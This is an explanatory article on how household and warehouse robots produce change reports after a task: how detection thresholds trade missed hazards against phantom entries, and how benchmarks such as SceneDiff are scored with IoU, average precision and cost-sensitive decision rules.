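# Detection thresholds, alarm fatigue and metrics for robot change reports

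## What is a robot's change report, and what does its threshold decide?

A change report is the list of differences a robot produces after comparing a scene before and after a task. A household robot might scan a kitchen, cook in it, scan it again and list what is now different: a cup on the counter, a chair by the window, a burner that was off and is now on. Each entry in the list is a claim that one object was added, removed, moved, replaced or altered.

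*SceneDiff* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likens the task to the "diff" command, which compares two text files. Text files can be compared exactly, character by character, but two scans of a room never match, because the camera takes another path, the light shifts, or a pan blocks the view of a bottle. Software therefore gives each difference a change score, a number expressing how strongly the evidence suggests that something really changed. A difference goes on the list if its score is at or above a cut-off called the threshold.

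### From two scans to a list

SceneDiff is a convenient example because its steps are explicit. A 3D reconstruction model first jointly places the frames of both videos in one coordinate system, using the parts of the room that did not move. The program then pairs frames that show largely the same part of the scene, so it does not compare a view of the sink with a view of the door. A segmentation model divides each frame into regions that roughly match the objects.

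The method then computes a change score as a weighted sum of three cues. The first is whether the camera now sees farther than before at the spot where an object, such as a kettle, stood. If it does, the object has probably gone. If it sees less far, something new may be standing there or something may be blocking the view, so the method ignores that case and finds new objects by running the comparison in the other direction. The second cue is whether the spot still looks the same, and the third is whether anything in the other view resembles the object.

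A candidate change is a difference that has been scored but not yet listed in the report. SceneDiff keeps the regions that score above the threshold, merges those that belong to the same object, and labels each object. An object that it can match across the two videos is "moved". An unmatched object is "removed" if it comes from the first video and "added" if it comes from the second.

Other systems order the steps differently. In *Is It Still There?*, Xie, Li and Meng (2026) start from SceneDiff's candidates, about eleven per pair of scans. They compute where each object should appear in the other scan and ask a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) whether the object is still there. They then use the model's answers to compute a new score, and apply the threshold last.

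In every version, the threshold can only choose among candidates. According to Xie and colleagues, SceneDiff's candidates cover about three quarters of the changed objects in their main test set, so the remaining quarter is lost before any threshold applies. The problem is worse for some hazards. Wu and colleagues leave changes of state, such as bread becoming toast, to future work, and a burner being switched on is a change of state. A burner that was on during both scans makes no difference between them, so even a perfect change report would omit it.

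### Phantom, trivial and hazardous changes

A report may go to a resident, the robot's remote operator, or a downstream checker. A downstream checker is a program, often a language or vision-language model, that reads the report and decides what needs action. Each recipient gets a mix of three kinds of entry.

A phantom change is an entry for an object that did not change. Phantoms are common when a general-purpose model handles the whole task. Xie and colleagues tested three open vision-language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, without training them for the task, on pairs of image sets. Each pair was cut from a single video in which nothing had changed, but the models reported changes on 83% to 93% of the pairs. In the harder version, where the two sets showed different halves of a room, one model flagged 268 of 289 pairs and reported an average of four phantom changes per pair. It treated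 objects visible in only one set as added or removed. Specialised mapping software also produces phantoms. *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes its detector's low precision to large furniture, which the software splits into several objects that then register false changes.

A trivial change, like the moved cup, is real but calls for no action. A hazardous change is real and could cause harm if nobody acts on it. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a text-based benchmark of household tasks, gives typical examples of hazards an agent can leave behind, such as a burner left on, a running tap, or an open fridge or microwave. It also grades hazards from low to severe, since an open cabinet is less urgent than a lit burner. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots, the heating-pan task requires the stove to be off at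 the end.

Whether a change is trivial or hazardous depends on the reader as much as on the room. The best evidence for this comes from a phone app, not a robot. For *StateScribe*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 blind and low-vision people and then built an app that announces what has changed since the user's last visit to a place. One survey respondent had fallen over a chair left in a walking path at home. In the later trial with nine users, a participant asked the app not to announce a chair ahead when the cane had already found it. The change is the same in both cases. The tidying robot that Wu and colleagues demonstrate uses the list to restore a table to its original layout, so a moved cup is exactly what it should act on.

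Phantom and trivial changes make up the needless entries, which a reader sees but need not act on. Better sensing removes phantoms, but it doesn't remove trivial changes, because they really happened.

### Two decisions, one threshold

Whoever compiles a change report has to settle two matters for each candidate: whether the object changed, and whether the reader needs to hear of it. The change score bears only on the first. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, a system for robots that patrol warehouses, make this easy to see, because their score is a plain comparison of probabilities. For each object on the robot's map the system estimates how likely it is that the object persisted, that another has replaced it, or that it is gone, and computes the log-odds of change:

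L = log [ (P(replaced) + P(removed)) / P(persisted) ]

At L = 0, change and no change are equally likely. Xu and colleagues set the threshold by replaying the robot's first tour, during which nothing changed, and choosing a value that only an acceptable share of unchanged objects would exceed. The formula has no term for harm, so a missing fire extinguisher and a missing empty box get the same score if the evidence for each is equally strong.

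A less important change can also have stronger evidence than a more important one. In an invented example with scores between 0 and 1, a moved chair gets 0.9, a reflection on the oven door 0.5 and a newly lit burner 0.4. With a threshold of 0.45, the report lists the chair and the reflection but omits the burner. With a threshold of 0.35, it lists all three. No threshold lets it list the burner alone, because the burner's score is the lowest. Some measurements support this worry. The system of Xie and colleagues found 69% of large changed objects but 26% of small ones, though the test set held only 29 small ones.

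Systems do make the second decision, whether a change matters enough to report, often through rules that look purely technical. *OASIS-Map* (2026), which labels objects as static, appeared, disappeared or moved, uses a displacement threshold to ignore small shifts. This keeps many nudged cups out of the report, but it would also omit a towel that had slid a few centimetres towards a flame. Chang and colleagues filter candidates by size and by the model's confidence, and their app skips comparisons whose changes it has already announced. Size and distance are rough stand-ins for importance. A separate harm rating, similar to CAPSafe's severity levels, would address importance directly, but the scores in SceneDiff, FOCUS and *Is It Still There?* don't include one. Users of those systems who want a shorter list have to require stronger evidence, which removes weakly supported hazards along with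 false detections.

### The basic rates, in an invented kitchen

Four rates describe what a threshold does, and an example with invented figures shows how they differ. A robot has mapped 200 objects in a kitchen. During a task, 10 of them change and 190 do not. At the chosen threshold, the robot lists 90% of the changed objects and wrongly lists 5% of the unchanged ones.

| Objects in one report | Listed | Not listed | Total |
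|---|---|---|---|
| Really changed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Did not change | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| Total | 18.5 | 181.5 | 200 |

The half objects are averages over many such reports.

Recall is the share of real changes that the report lists, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of unchanged objects that the report wrongly lists, here 9.5 of 190, or 5%. Both are calculated from the rows of the table. Precision, calculated from the first column, is the share of entries that are correct, here 9 of 18.5, or about 49%. The base rate is how common hazardous changes are before anyone looks at the evidence, and it depends on a further assumption given below. Changing the threshold changes the operating point, which is the pair of miss and false-positive rates, here 10% and 5%.

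About half of the list is false positives because the 5% false-positive rate applies to 190 unchanged objects, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 10 changed ones. In a task with three real changes, the same detector would list, on average, 2.7 of them and 9.85 false positives, and precision would drop to about 22%. If nothing had changed, the report would still have about ten entries.

Measured systems behave in much the same way, allowing for their different rules for matching entries to objects. In a large simulated warehouse with some boxes swapped for similar ones, Xu and colleagues' system found 56 of 82 replaced objects, with a false-positive rate of 5.4% and precision of 39%. When nothing had changed between visits, it flagged 3.2% of objects in the large warehouse and 10.3% in a small one. Xie and colleagues' system reached 62% precision, compared with 34% for SceneDiff,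 with recall near 60% for both. The invented kitchen is about average for phantoms, but its recall is rather high.

Suppose one task in 20 leaves a single hazardous change, and the robot detects it as reliably as any other change. Over 20 tasks, the reports contain 20 × 18.5 = 370 entries, of which 190 are phantoms and 180 are real changes. The hazard has a 90% chance of being reported, so the reports contain 0.9 hazards on average, or one in about 411 entries.

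The precision of the same reports is thus 49% if "correct" means that something really changed, and 0.24% if it means that the change is hazardous. A developer might quote the first figure when a resident cares about the second.

### Why a good detector gives such a list

The detector in this kitchen is somewhat useful. Across 20 tasks it compares 4,000 objects, one of which is hazardous, so the base rate is 1 in 4,000. Among the entries it reports, the rate is 1 in 411, nearly ten times higher. But the hazard was so rare to begin with that there are still 410 harmless entries for every hazardous one.

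Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same effect for software that detects computer break-ins. He began with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, the one sick person almost certainly tests positive, but so do about 100 healthy people. A positive result therefore means only about a 1% chance of disease. People tend to guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

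Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. The chance that an entry is hazardous depends on how often hazards occur, how often the report lists them, and how often it lists everything else:

P(hazard | listed) = P(hazard) × P(listed | hazard) / [ P(hazard) × P(listed | hazard) + P(no hazard) × P(listed | no hazard) ]

For the kitchen, P(hazard) is 1/4,000 and P(listed | hazard) is 0.9. The last term is about 9.2%, not 5%, because the other 3,999 objects include the trivial changes, nearly all of which the robot lists. The result is 0.24%, as before.

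Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed break-ins, limit how useful such a detector can be. He assumed a small computer site with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine. He expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all, an early description of what hospitals call alarm fatigue.

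His point carries over to the kitchen, with one difference:

| Change to the invented detector | Entries in 20 reports | Expected hazards listed | Entries per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 0.9 | 411 |
| Recall rises from 90% to 100% | 390 | 1.0 | 390 |
| False-positive rate falls from 5% to 1% | 218 | 0.9 | 242 |
| No phantoms at all | 180 | 0.9 | 200 |

Perfect recall hardly shortens the search, but reducing phantoms shortens it considerably. Eliminating false alarms would solve the problem for Axelsson's detector but not for the robot's, because the reader would still go through about 200 true entries for each hazard, nearly all of them minor changes such as moved cups. Shortening the list further requires deciding which changes are worth reporting.

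The assumption of one hazard in 20 tasks is the least well-supported number in this estimate. CAPSafe can't be used to improve it, because its designers put about seven possible after-task hazards in each scene. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. If one task in five left a hazard, the reader would find a hazard in about one of every 103 entries, compared with about one in 2,056 if only one task in a hundred did.

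## How are right and wrong entries counted, and how do current systems score?

In the invented kitchen, every entry was assumed to be plainly right or wrong. Real tests are harder to score. A robot that reports "bag added" has outlined a patch of an image or a cluster of points on its map, and the outline never fits the bag exactly. The robot may also have outlined only half the bag, outlined it twice, or called a moved bag an added one. Researchers settle such cases with a scoring rule, and the same output from SceneDiff scores 43.8 out of 100 under one rule and 18.5 under another.

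### Matching entries to objects

Scoring starts from the ground truth, a list of the changes that really happened. For the SceneDiff benchmark, Wu and colleagues put together 350 pairs of videos, 200 from varied everyday places and 150 from recordings of people cooking. They labeled each of the 1,009 changed objects with a name and a type of change and traced its outline in every frame that shows it.

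An entry counts as correct if its outline overlaps enough with that of a changed object. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them

A perfect outline has an IoU of 1, and two outlines that don't touch have an IoU of 0. Wu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5. This cut-off is part of the test, separate from the threshold that determines what the robot lists.

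Suppose an added bag fills 1,000 pixels and the software splits it into pieces of 600 and 400. The larger piece has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as correct, while the smaller has an IoU of 0.4 and counts as false. If the software split the bag into equal halves, neither would have an IoU above 0.5, and the test would record a missed bag and two false entries, even though a person reading the report would still learn about the bag.

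The rule also penalizes small errors more on thin objects. If a knife is 5 pixels wide and the software traces it 2 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the knife counts as missed. The same error on a chair 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of about 0.96.

Systems that place objects on a map sometimes use distance instead. *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation*, which describes a mapping system called FOUND-IT++, counts an entry as correct if it puts the object within one metre of its true centre. That limit is loose for a knife, since the back of a worktop can be within a metre of the floor in front of it.

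Most of these tests use one-to-one matching. In the SceneDiff benchmark, the scoring program goes through an image's entries in order of decreasing confidence and pairs each with a changed object that it overlaps. Once an object has a match, any further entry for it counts as a false positive, however accurate its outline. Without this rule, a system could list one easy object ten times and be credited with ten correct entries.

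### One invented report under three rules

Suppose that during a task a knife and a cup were moved, a sponge was taken out of the room and a bag was brought in. The robot's report has six entries, none of them about the sponge.

| Entry | What really happened | If type doesn't matter | If type must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife removed | Knife moved | Correct | False |
| Knife added | Knife moved | False (duplicate) | False |
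| Cup moved | Cup moved | Correct | Correct |
| Bag added, larger piece | Bag added | Correct | Correct |
| Bag added, smaller piece | Bag added | False (duplicate) | False |
| Chair moved | Nothing | False | False |

A third way to score the report is to merge entries for the same object before counting, which leaves four entries, one each for the knife, cup, bag and chair. The last column below gives F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low (it is twice their product divided by their sum).

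| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type ignored | 3/6 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% | 0.60 |
| Type required | 2/6 = 33% | 2/4 = 50% | 0.40 |
| Duplicates merged, type ignored | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% | 0.75 |

"Correct" means "really changed" throughout, and not "hazardous".

The robot's cameras and software did the same work in all three rows. The fairest row depends on who reads the report. The second bag entry takes a resident only a moment to read, so merging the two pieces before scoring does little harm, provided the robot also merges them before it shows the list. But for a hazard such as the knife, a wrong type can be as bad as a miss. A resident who reads both entries will probably guess that the knife moved, but a downstream checker that handles entries one at a time may treat "knife removed" as meaning that somebody put the knife away, when it is lying somewhere new.

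In SceneDiff, the knife is listed twice when the software fails to match it across the two videos. Merging the two entries could also correct the change type, because an object that vanished from one place and appeared in another has moved.

### Average precision

The three rows above describe a finished list, with the threshold already fixed. Research papers often give average precision (AP) instead, which covers every threshold at once. To compute it, sort the entries by confidence and go down the list, as if lowering the threshold one entry at a time. At each entry that matches a new object, work out the precision so far. Then add up these values and divide by the number of real changes:

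AP = (sum of the precision at each correct entry) / (number of real changes)

A missed object adds nothing to the sum, so AP can never exceed recall. (Some benchmarks smooth the precision values first, which gives slightly higher results.)

In this example, the invented report is scored with type ignored, and the assumed confidence scores rank the cup first, then the chair, the first knife entry, the larger piece of the bag and the two duplicates. Precision is 1/1 at the cup, 2/3 at the knife and 3/4 at the bag. No entry matches the sponge, so it contributes 0, and AP is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.60. If the chair ranked first, AP would be 0.48, and if it ranked last, AP would be 0.75. Precision and recall for the full list are the same in all three cases.

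AP thus measures how well a system scores real changes above false ones, which is useful to a developer before choosing a threshold. But it is a poor guide to what the reader will see. With the chair in last place, all three false entries come after the last correct one, so the AP is 0.75, the same as it would be with no false entries. Adding a hundred more false entries at the bottom of the list would not change it.

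AP also needs confidence scores that can rank the entries, and language models don't reliably provide them. Wu and colleagues found that vision-language models tend to give a few round values, such as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. To compute AP for such a model, they used the confidence scores of a second program, which locates the named objects in the images. The resulting AP depends partly on how well the second program's scores rank the entries.

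### What pixel scores hide

An older and simpler approach is to count correctly labelled pixels, 3D points or voxels (small cubes of space) instead of objects. No one has to decide what counts as a duplicate, but large objects carry more weight than small ones. If a blanket covering 50,000 pixels and a knife covering 300 both changed, a system that finds only the blanket has a pixel recall of 99.4% and an object recall of 50%.

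The two kinds of score can rank versions of a system in opposite orders. When Wu and colleagues tested SceneDiff with only its depth cue (whether the camera now sees farther than before), pixel overlap on the varied videos rose from 39.1 to 41.2, but AP for whole objects in a scene fell from 22.8 to 12.5. With only the two appearance cues instead, pixel overlap fell to 34.6 and AP rose to 25.4. The researchers suspect that the depth cue is too sensitive to small errors in the 3D reconstruction and can't detect flat or very small objects.

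An older study found a similar result in real rooms. *PlaneSDF-based Change Detection for Long-term Dense Mapping* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares a new method with an earlier one on scans of five indoor scenes into which people had brought new objects. Besides precision and recall for 3D points, it counts the objects that each method missed completely, with no points detected. The new method had higher average point recall, 0.86 against 0.74, but summed over the five scenes it missed 24 whole objects, while the earlier method missed 12. It seems to have covered the objects it found more fully but missed more objects altogether. It also produced fewer false clusters, 53 against 162, so a reader would have had far fewer false entries to check.

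Voxel accuracy can also fail to separate a good system from a poor one when most voxels are easy to get right. In *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?*, Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues (2025) built a robot that keeps a map of an office up to date as people move things around. They rearranged a single office and compared the robot's map with a laser scan, looking only at the space around the moved objects. The map was right for 87.1% of voxels. A version of the robot that could not update objects, and so left chairs on the map after they had been moved, was still right for 83.2%. Precision separated the two versions far better, at 71.2% against 44.1%.

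### SceneDiff's scores

Wu and colleagues report three measures. The first is pixel overlap in each image. The second is AP for objects in each image, so a chair visible in 20 frames is scored 20 times. The third is AP for objects in the whole scene. For this, the system must recognise that the chair in all those frames is one object, and its combined outlines must overlap the true ones by more than half across both videos. They consider this the most important measure, since a warehouse operator wants to know about pallets rather than pixels. Their supplement also gives a stricter version that requires the right type of change.

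| Measure (0 to 100) | SceneDiff, varied scenes | Language model, varied scenes | SceneDiff, kitchens | Language model, kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image (IoU) | 39.1 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 12.4 |
| Objects per image (AP) | 43.8 | 7.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 |
| Objects per scene (AP) | 22.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Objects per scene, right type (AP) | 18.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

The bottom row is the closest to a change report, because an entry in such a report is a claim that one object changed in one particular way. It also has the lowest score in every column. The kitchen scenes are harder than the others because they are cluttered and the person cooking wears the camera. They are also the closest in the benchmark to a household robot's work.

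Even if type were ignored, both entries for the invented knife would be false under the per-scene rule if the knife takes up the same number of pixels in each video. The true outline of a moved knife covers its pixels in both videos, while an entry for a removed knife covers only those in the first. Even a perfect "removed" entry would therefore have an IoU of 0.5, and the rule requires more than that.

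Some misses are unavoidable with camera images alone. Wu and colleagues give the example of a row of identical cans. Someone moves the second can elsewhere and puts the third in its place. To a camera, this looks exactly as if only the third can had moved, so SceneDiff reports one change where the ground truth has two.

The language model in the table is Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from early 2025. Wu and colleagues prompted it to name the changed objects and used a separate program to find them in the frames. To check whether the low scores came from the naming or the finding, they also compared the model's answers with the ground truth by hand. On the varied scenes it correctly named 113 of 369 changed objects, a recall of 31%, but only about 6% of its 1,837 predictions were right. In the kitchens it named 42 of 327 objects, or 13%, and about 5% of its 792 predictions were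 right. The varied test set has 150 pairs of videos, so the model reported about 12 changes per pair when on average 2.5 objects had changed. Newer models may well do better, but a user of this one would have had to pick out the real changes from many false ones.

SceneDiff does much better on RC-3D, an older and easier test, where its AP is 65.3. RC-3D consists of 100 pairs of single images, and each pair has exactly one changed object.

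### One system, five results

Two other groups have since run the software from Bogenberger and colleagues' robot on scenes they chose from 3RScan, a public collection of repeated scans of indoor rooms. Comparing the results helps show how much a score depends on the test.

| Tested by | What counts as a change | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogenberger and colleagues, in offices | An addition or removal, found within 5 or 10 minutes | 95% | Not given |
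| *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation*, 110 pairs of scans | An object that appeared, placed within 1 m | 23% | 6% |
| *OASIS-Map*, room scans | 3D points of objects that appeared or disappeared | 35% | 14% |
| *OASIS-Map*, room scans | 3D points of objects that moved | 12% | 35% |
| *OASIS-Map*, room scans | A moved object recognised as the same object | 17% | 100% |

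These figures don't contradict each other. The 95% is an average over two office environments that counts a moved object as both a removal and an addition and doesn't account for false entries. The number of changes seems small, since one of the four values in the average is 90.9%, which matches 10 out of 11. The 95% also depends as much on where the robot went as on what it noticed. In the larger environment, the same robot found none of the removals in the ten minutes allowed when it followed a fixed patrol pattern, and all of them when it chose its own route.

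The other two groups gave the software recorded scans, so it could not choose its own route. They were also testing a competitor to their own system and may have put less effort into making it perform well. But a large part of the gap must come from the definitions, because *OASIS-Map* itself reports recalls of both 12% and 35% on the same collection.

FOUND-IT++ shows the same spread. On the 110 pairs of scans, it found 41% of the objects that had appeared, with a precision of 6.4%, or about 15 wrong entries for each right one. The low precision comes from split furniture, which is a worse form of the invented bag error. Nobody touched the sofa, so none of its pieces matches a real change. Merging the pieces would at least reduce several false entries to one.

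On a real robot, the same system looked nearly perfect. In each of ten runs across five rooms, an experimenter swapped the positions of two of the four objects the robot had been asked to remember. The robot detected all 20 disappearances and found 18 of the 20 objects in their new places. But it had been told which four objects to look for, half of them had moved, and most were small items such as a stapler or a soda can. None was a sofa. The results don't include a count of false alarms, so they can't be compared with the 6.4%.

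*OASIS-Map* reports an F1 of 0.783 for replaced cars, measured by 3D points, in a car park where different cars had taken over the same spaces. On the room scans, its F1 for moved objects was 0.353 by points and 0.667 when scored only on whether the system recognised an object as the same one in its new position. The 0.667 is based on just 12 moved objects, of which the system recognised six. Some other results from that small test need caution, because the recall for removed objects is given as 0.889, which no whole number of objects out of the stated total of 11 can produce.

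### Why there is no league table

These scores can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. *OASIS-Map*'s 78 is an F1 for points on cars, FOUND-IT++'s 41 is a recall for objects that appeared, and SceneDiff's 23 is an AP for objects of any kind.

The systems use different lists of possible changes. SceneDiff reports a moved object as one change, but the office robot's test counts it as two. The FOUND-IT++ test has no category for moved objects because researchers disagree on what "moved" should mean. *OASIS-Map* treats a replaced car as a combination of one car disappearing and another appearing in the same spot.

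Ground truth differs even where the scans are the same. *OASIS-Map* added changes to small objects that 3RScan's original labels had left out. *FOUND-IT++* dropped vague labels such as "item" and some structural ones, and gave its system the names of all remaining objects in the scene. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different lists of what to find.

The denominator also varies, and may be the number of points, objects, or objects that a robot could reach in ten minutes. The false-positive rates reported for the FOCUS warehouse robot use the number of unchanged objects.

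Comparisons within one test are safer. FOUND-IT++ and the office robot's software had the same scans and camera positions, so it is fair to conclude that FOUND-IT++ found nearly twice as many new objects at about the same precision. Even then, the ranking can depend on the type of change. In the room scans of *OASIS-Map*, a simple method that only measures distances between points had the best F1 for objects that appeared or disappeared, 0.314 against 0.241 for *OASIS-Map*. That method does not represent objects, so it could not report that one had moved.

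### Changes the robot was not there to see

Scores look best when the denominator leaves out whatever the system had no chance to observe. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, describe a robot that learns which objects belong to whom by watching an office. A language model decides whether the robot should stay in a room or go to another one. They tested this decision-making on 15 synthetic logs of office life, in which a change could be an object or person appearing or disappearing, or people starting to do something else. Recall was 85.0% and precision was 86.0%.

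That recall covers only changes that happened while the robot was in the room. On average, 63 changes per log happened while it was there and about 400 while it was elsewhere. Huber and colleagues call the 63 "events" and the 400 "episodes", so the two counts may not use quite the same unit. If they do, the robot detected about 54 of 463 changes, or 12%.

Computing recall this way usefully separates the skill of noticing a change from the skill of being in the right place, and Huber and colleagues openly state the definition and the number of unobserved changes. But it can favour the wrong version of a system. They also tried a version that always moved on to the most promising room. It left 107 changes per log unobserved, compared with 400 for the standard version, though it made 105 moves between rooms instead of 30. Yet its F1 was lower, at 76.4% compared with 85.0%.

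A robot that scans a kitchen before and after cooking has a smaller version of this problem, since a pan may hide part of the worktop in one of the scans. The SceneDiff benchmark largely avoids it by asking people to film similar parts of the scene in both videos. *OASIS-Map* reports an object as appeared or disappeared only if at least half of the object's volume lies in space that the robot observed on the other visit, and otherwise labels it "unknown". Such a label would be worth keeping in a change report, because readers will assume that the robot checked any object left off the list and found no change, when it may never have seen that corner of the room.

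### Which objects did they miss?

None of these scores shows whether the missed objects were the dangerous ones. Suppose two robots each report three of the four changes in the invented example and nothing else. One omits the sponge and the other omits the knife, which now lies at the edge of the worktop within a child's reach. Both have a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%.

The labels in the datasets don't show whether the missed changes were dangerous. Wu and colleagues recorded each changed object's size and whether it can bend or fold, so they could work out whether SceneDiff misses more small things than large ones, but they did not record whether an object could hurt anyone. Fu and colleagues mention that their method missed a baseball under a table, but most papers give only totals. The *OASIS-Map* evaluation also excludes changes within an object, such as a door opening, so an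 oven door left open would count as neither a hit nor a miss.

FOUND-IT++ comes closest to taking an object's importance into account. Its developers argue that a robot looking after a workshop needs to keep track of the tools but can ignore papers shifting on a bench, so the system looks only for kinds of object that someone has asked about. A household could ask about knives, pans and medicine bottles. But the evaluation gives each object the same weight. To weight misses by harm, someone would first have to label every object in the test for the harm it could do.

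## Where should the threshold sit when misses and false alarms have different costs?

Labels for harm would show that missing the knife is worse than missing the sponge, but whoever sets the threshold also has to decide how much worse, because a lower threshold catches more hazards but also adds needless entries to the report. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in a 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

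### Overlapping scores

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of pressure inside the eye, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its simplified version, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading from 10 to 40 can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the cut-off to 20 reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. Signal detection theory calls this cut-off the criterion, and in a change report it is the threshold.

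Change scores overlap in the same way. A reflection can raise the score of an oven door that nobody touched, and a small knife can move without raising its own score much. If the scores of changed and unchanged objects follow two bell curves of equal width, a single number, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures how far apart the curves are:

d′ = (mean score of changed objects − mean score of unchanged objects) / standard deviation

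At d′ = 0 the scores don't help distinguish changed objects from unchanged ones. The hit rate and false-alarm rate at any one threshold are enough to calculate d′. The invented kitchen detector reports 90% of changed objects and 5% of unchanged ones, so its threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean for changed objects and 1.64 above the mean for unchanged ones. Its d′ is the sum of these two distances, about 2.9.

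Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict thresholds are near the bottom left corner, where the robot lists almost nothing, and lenient ones are near the top right, where it lists almost everything. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen changed object scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

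### A better detector or a moved threshold

Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms, while better sensing can reduce both. In the kitchen, lowering the threshold until the robot lists 95% of changed objects would double the false-positive rate to 10% and lengthen the average report from 18.5 entries to 28.5. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% while keeping recall at 90% would require a better detector, with a d′ of about 3.6. Raising the threshold to reach that 1% rate with the current detector would drop recall below 75%.

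Swets and colleagues describe a study of mammograms in which the curve did rise. General radiologists read a set of images in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the share of cancers they found rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept finding 67% and cut the false-positive rate to 8%.

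Moving the threshold, by contrast, raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. In an illustration from the same article, a radiologist who acts on a 2% chance of cancer instead of a 5% chance finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but also flags 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ is almost the same at both thresholds (1.64 at 2% and 1.68 at 5%), so the radiologist is no better at telling the two groups apart.

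When people have no agreed threshold, they each set their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-positive rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

### The rule for the lowest expected cost

Let p be the probability that a candidate change is hazardous, C_FA the cost of a needless entry and C_miss the cost of leaving out a hazard. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Listing the candidate costs C_FA if it is harmless, which is an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Leaving it out costs C_miss if it is hazardous, an expected cost of p × C_miss. Listing is at least as cheap when

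(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the rule:

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version for any program that sorts cases into two classes. Acting on the less likely possibility often leads to the smallest expected loss. In Elkan's example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

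Suppose missing a hazard is 500 times as bad as showing a needless entry. The robot should then show any entry whose probability of being a hazard is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. In the kitchen example, the average entry has a probability of 1 in 411, or about 0.24%. So if the robot knew only that an entry had reached the list, it should show it, even though the entry is almost certainly harmless.

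The margin is small, and it depends on the assumption that listing a hazard prevents the harm. If the resident overlooked one listed hazard in five, listing would save an average of 400 instead of 500. The threshold would rise to 1/401, or about 0.25%, and the average entry would fall just below it.

Entries also vary widely around the average. A candidate that barely reaches the threshold is much less likely to be a real change than one with a high score. With the bell curves above, an entry at the kitchen's threshold has only a 0.04% probability of being a hazard. Applying the rule to each candidate separately therefore removes the weakest entries. The table gives the threshold's effects for several costs of a miss, with the same detector and rate of one hazard in 20 tasks.

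| Cost of a missed hazard (needless entry = 1) | Hazard probability needed | Recall | False-positive rate | Entries per report | Entries per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 72% | 1% | 9 | 252 |
| 2,400 | 0.04% | 90% | 5% | 18.5 | 411 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 94% | 8% | 25 | 537 |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 99% | 28% | 63 | 1,273 |

The second row shows the kitchen's original threshold. Anyone who chooses it is implicitly treating a missed hazard as about 2,400 times as bad as a needless entry.

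The textbook rule thus produces long lists when misses are much worse than false alarms. A kitchen fire could easily be 50,000 times as bad as reading a needless line about a cup, and at that ratio the average report has 63 entries, 53 of them phantoms. If a miss were less than 199 times as bad as a needless entry, the robot should report nothing. Only one real change in 200 is hazardous in this kitchen, and the change score doesn't distinguish hazardous changes from harmless ones, so no entry can have a hazard probability above 0.5%.

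### Where the base rate comes in

Bayes' theorem turns the rule into a condition on the strength of the evidence:

P(evidence | hazard) / P(evidence | no hazard) ≥ [P(no hazard) / P(hazard)] × (C_FA / C_miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a hazard is to produce this evidence than a harmless object is. This ratio equals the slope of the ROC curve for hazards at that threshold. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this form in 1954, with extra terms for the benefits of correct decisions. In the kitchen, where one object in 4,000 is hazardous, the right side is 3,999/500, or about 8. A hazard is about 9.8 times as likely as a harmless object to reach the list, which is above 8, so the average entry passes, as it did before.

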